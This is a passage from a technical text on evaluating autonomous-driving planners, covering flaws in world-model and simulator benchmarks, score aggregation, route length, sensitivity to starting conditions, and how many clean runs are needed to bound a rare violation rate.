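An engineer who knew the error rates could work out the true success rate from the measured one. But the error rates depend on the states and actions that the policy produces, so they can change with the policy. In the WoVR experiment, success inside the first world model kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. To check the error rates for a new policy, the engineer has to run the test they hoped to avoid, with the policy operating outside the model.

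### What closed-loop tests leave out

Conventional simulators also have errors, and a planner may suit one simulator better than another. In *LaWanle*, models passed an average of 64% of turns on the benchmark their developers had used for training or reporting results, and 36% on the other two. Some developers had never trained on their benchmark's scenes, but they may still have favoured model versions that scored well on it. Zhao and colleagues show other defects in existing simulators, such as lane markings that differ between the front and rear cameras and blurred areas around moving cars that a planner can mistake for obstacles.

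Designers of benchmarks for the CARLA driving simulator usually configure traffic by hand. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) criticise this traffic as unrepresentative of real roads, so in *DriveE2E* they import 800 traffic scenes filmed at 15 intersections in Beijing. The imported vehicles follow their recorded paths and don't react to the tested car. If that car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it. Yu and colleagues accept this limitation because simulating reactions for so many vehicles would be slow, and existing models of reactive traffic can produce erratic behaviour at busy junctions.

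Tests that script hazards at fixed times can also miss failures. Suppose a script makes a van pull out five seconds after the start, just ahead of a car travelling at normal speed. A slow planner will still be far away and will pass the test without facing the hazard. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the timing, routes and roles of other vehicles while the test runs. It also gives separate scores for whether the intended encounter took place and how the planner handled it.

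Scripted traffic can also be too aggressive. In a quarter of the scenarios in HUGSIM, one of the simulators in *LaWanle*, another vehicle steers into the tested car. The recorded human drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 without the scripted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The overall score mostly reflects how a model responds to this traffic, so two models that both scored 0.46 passed different shares of the turns, 51% and 68%.

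The way a benchmark combines its results also affects which behaviour it rewards. A driving score that multiplies penalties can reward a car for stopping early on a long route, since driving further risks more infractions. On a short route, a crash near the end lowers the score only slightly because the car has already covered most of the distance. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examines the comfort score in Bench2Drive. The score's thresholds come from expert driving sampled ten times a second, and earlier work had not checked whether those thresholds still measure comfort in a closed-loop test.

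Scores on short routes may not predict scores on long ones, either. The HiP-AD planner scored 86.8 on the short routes of Bench2Drive but 7 on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, according to Nguyen and colleagues. An older planner with a slightly lower Bench2Drive score reached 23 on Longest6 v2. Long routes give a car more opportunities to drift and contain more difficult situations.

A planner can pass or fail the same turn depending on small differences in how it starts. *LaWanle* ran each HUGSIM turn from eight starting points that differed slightly in position, heading or speed. Most models passed from some starting points and failed from others on between 23% and 41% of turns. One run per scenario is therefore weak evidence of whether a planner can handle it.

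### How many clean runs a rare violation needs

A policy that never fails in a test may still violate its constraint in operation. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ per run, $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

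| Clean runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 220 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row corresponds to the 25 trips in each evaluation by Codevilla and colleagues, and the second to one clean pass through Bench2Drive's 220 routes. Neither would show that a car is safe enough for public roads. One violation raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so supporting an upper limit of 0.1% would take about 4,700 runs in total.

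Comparing two good policies takes even more runs. Suppose one violates its constraint in 1 run out of 1,000 and the other in 2. A tester needs roughly 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble those in operation. Repeating the same 220 routes 100 times does not provide 22,000 independent samples of real driving, because a hazard missing from the routes is missing from every repetition. Adding dangerous scenes makes failures easier to find, but the failure rate then applies to that mix of scenes. To convert it into a rate for the road, the tester must know how often each kind of scene occurs there.

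The count also applies only to the policy that made the runs. If an engineer retrains a robot after 3,000 clean runs, those runs are still evidence about the new policy where it behaves like the old one. But to establish the same 0.1% limit without assuming the two behave alike, the engineer needs another 3,000 clean runs.
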